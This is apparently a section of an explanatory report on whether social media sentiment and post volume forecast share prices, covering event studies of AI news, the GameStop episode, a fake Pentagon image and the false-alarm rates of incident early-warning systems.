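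Even so, past sentiment helped to forecast share returns for only three of the 30 companies. If the tests were independent, three or more companies would show this result by chance about 19% of the time. Past returns helped to forecast sentiment for ten companies, so people reacted to prices more often than they anticipated them.

The number of tweets was more useful. For ten companies, it helped forecast the size of the next price changes, but not their direction. This could help a company that wants to know when to expect large price changes. The tests compared tweets only with past prices, not with news coverage, so the tweets may have just reflected the news.

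Ranco and colleagues also carried out an event study, the standard method for measuring how an event affects a share price. It compares the actual return with the return that would have been expected without the event:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Researchers usually estimate the expected return from how the share has moved with the rest of the market, in this case over the previous 120 trading days. Suppose a company's shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day after an incident, the market falls by 1% and the shares fall by 4%. Their expected return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −2.8%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days to get a cumulative abnormal return.

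Ranco and colleagues used as events 260 days on which the number of tweets about a company peaked. Cumulative abnormal returns were positive after peaks with positive sentiment and negative after peaks with negative sentiment, with a typical size of 1% to 2%. Nearly half of the peaks coincided with quarterly earnings announcements, which are known to move prices, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed these announcements.

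An investor could not have traded on these peaks in the same way, because the researchers identified them afterwards. A peak was roughly a day with more than three times the typical number of tweets in an 11-day period that included the five days after it. The cut-offs for positive and negative sentiment also came from the full set of 260 events. Since the returns are cumulative, a jump on the day of the peak would stay in the total on later days even if the price did not move again. Ranco and colleagues suggested that the results opened the way "if not to forecasting, then at least to 'now-casting'", or estimating what is happening at the moment.

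Results also depend on the platform. *The Social Signal* compared three social platforms and found that their users tended to discuss the same companies on the same day, with more than two thirds of the variation in attention common to all three. Sentiment had very little in common across the platforms, and how well it predicted the next day's returns also varied. A forecast built on sentiment from one platform may therefore fail on another, even if users of both are discussing the same incident.

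Lachana and Schröder found that sentiment in articles on Seeking Alpha, a site for investors, was related to short-term market returns, but that the effect was temporary. For a company worried about lasting damage after an incident, a temporary fall would be very different from a permanent one.

### Event studies of AI news

Event studies of AI have mostly looked at new products rather than incidents. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) examined how the shares of 31 companies reacted to news about AI agents. One example was Anthropic's claim that its AI tools could help modernise software written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. This was potentially bad news for companies paid to maintain old software.

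The shares of eight such companies had an average cumulative abnormal return of −6.4% over the three days centred on the event on 24 February. Without the first day, the return was only −0.9%, so about 5.5 points of the fall came on 23 February, when the financial network CNBC covered the story. A forecast based on posts from 24 February would have come too late for most of the fall.

Gong calls the study exploratory, and the choice of date is one reason for caution. The main analysis focused on 24 February partly because the differences between groups of companies were clearest then. The same eight companies had average returns of −2.2% and almost zero around two other announcements. Their share prices also reacted to the same news at the same time, so they provide much less evidence than eight separate events would.

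A larger study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), measured how closely each company's share price had followed growth in the use of more than 400 AI models. In the five days around major model releases, the companies whose share prices had followed AI use most closely gained 1.7% more than those whose prices had followed it least. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, the difference was 0.9% and only marginally significant.

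In that study, Borri and colleagues tested whether public attention to AI, measured with Google searches, could explain their results. Across all weeks, the difference between the two groups of companies was 0.60% a week, and 0.69% when they controlled for attention. A researcher who claims that the frames in posts forecast prices should likewise show that the frames add predictive power beyond the number of posts or searches.

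A brief search found no event studies of AI incidents, so it seems that no one has tested whether posts about such incidents forecast share prices. Testing this with a single incident would be difficult. If a company's daily abnormal returns typically vary by 2%, the margin of error for a three-day total is 1.96 × 2 × √3, or about 6.8 percentage points, so a 4% fall would be within the normal range. With 30 similar but independent incidents, the margin for the average would shrink to about 1.2 points.

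An event study that takes its cases only from AI incident databases can miss incidents with an obvious connection to markets. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of financial regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors caused by AI systems, none of which was in any of four well-known AI incident databases. The paper also describes 2,999 artificial records generated from these cases. The artificial records may be useful for designing a database, but they contain no new evidence about how markets react, so they can't show whether a warning system would work.

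### When posts move the market

Sometimes posts come before a price change because they caused it. In January 2021, members of the Reddit community r/WallStreetBets encouraged each other to buy shares in GameStop, a struggling video game retailer. Large investors had bet that the price would fall, and many lost heavily when it soared. *The echo chamber effect resounds on financial markets* (Gianstefani, Longo and Riccaboni, 2022) presents an alert system for such episodes. The system first looks for unusual levels of activity, then checks the network of users for signs that they are trying to coordinate.

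Gianstefani and colleagues compared GameStop and the cinema chain AMC, whose shares had become famous for this kind of trading, with Apple and Microsoft. The comparison helps to explain what coordination looks like, but the researchers chose GameStop and AMC after the dramatic price changes. A stricter test would apply the same rules to thousands of companies without knowing which share prices were about to soar, and count the false alarms.

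A false post can move prices too. On 22 May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter with help from accounts that had paid verification badges. The Dow fell about 80 points (roughly 0.25%) within four minutes and recovered a few minutes later. Local officials said there had been no explosion.

The timing strongly suggests that the image caused the fall, although other news can affect an index in any given minute. The episode doesn't show that an ordinary count of posts can forecast the market. Someone would have had to notice the image, guess how traders would react and place a trade within minutes. A study that used closing prices, as most of the studies above did, would not have shown the fall.

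### Early warning

Posts might be more useful for detecting incidents than for forecasting their consequences. Google's study of AI harms on Reddit found complaints about withdrawn AI companions within days, but Rowe and colleagues leave open whether users' worries are reliable early signals. The public learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face, so most posts could only follow the announcement. People are more likely to be the first to detect a problem they experience themselves, such as a chatbot that starts giving dangerous advice.

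A useful warning system needs few false alarms as well as speed. Suppose software watches posts about 1,000 AI products and wrongly raises an alarm for one in a thousand of them each day. If it also detects 12 real incidents a year, it will raise about 365 false alarms in that time, and only 12 of its 377 alarms, or 3%, will be correct. That might be acceptable if someone can check each alarm in a few minutes, but not if each one triggers a public warning or a sale of shares.

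Posts blaming AI can also trigger an alarm when AI isn't involved, as they might have during the ground stop in November 2026. To measure how often this happens, the operators would have to record every alarm at the time and later check which ones were right. They would also need to record when the first news report appeared, because an alarm is an early warning only if it comes before the news.
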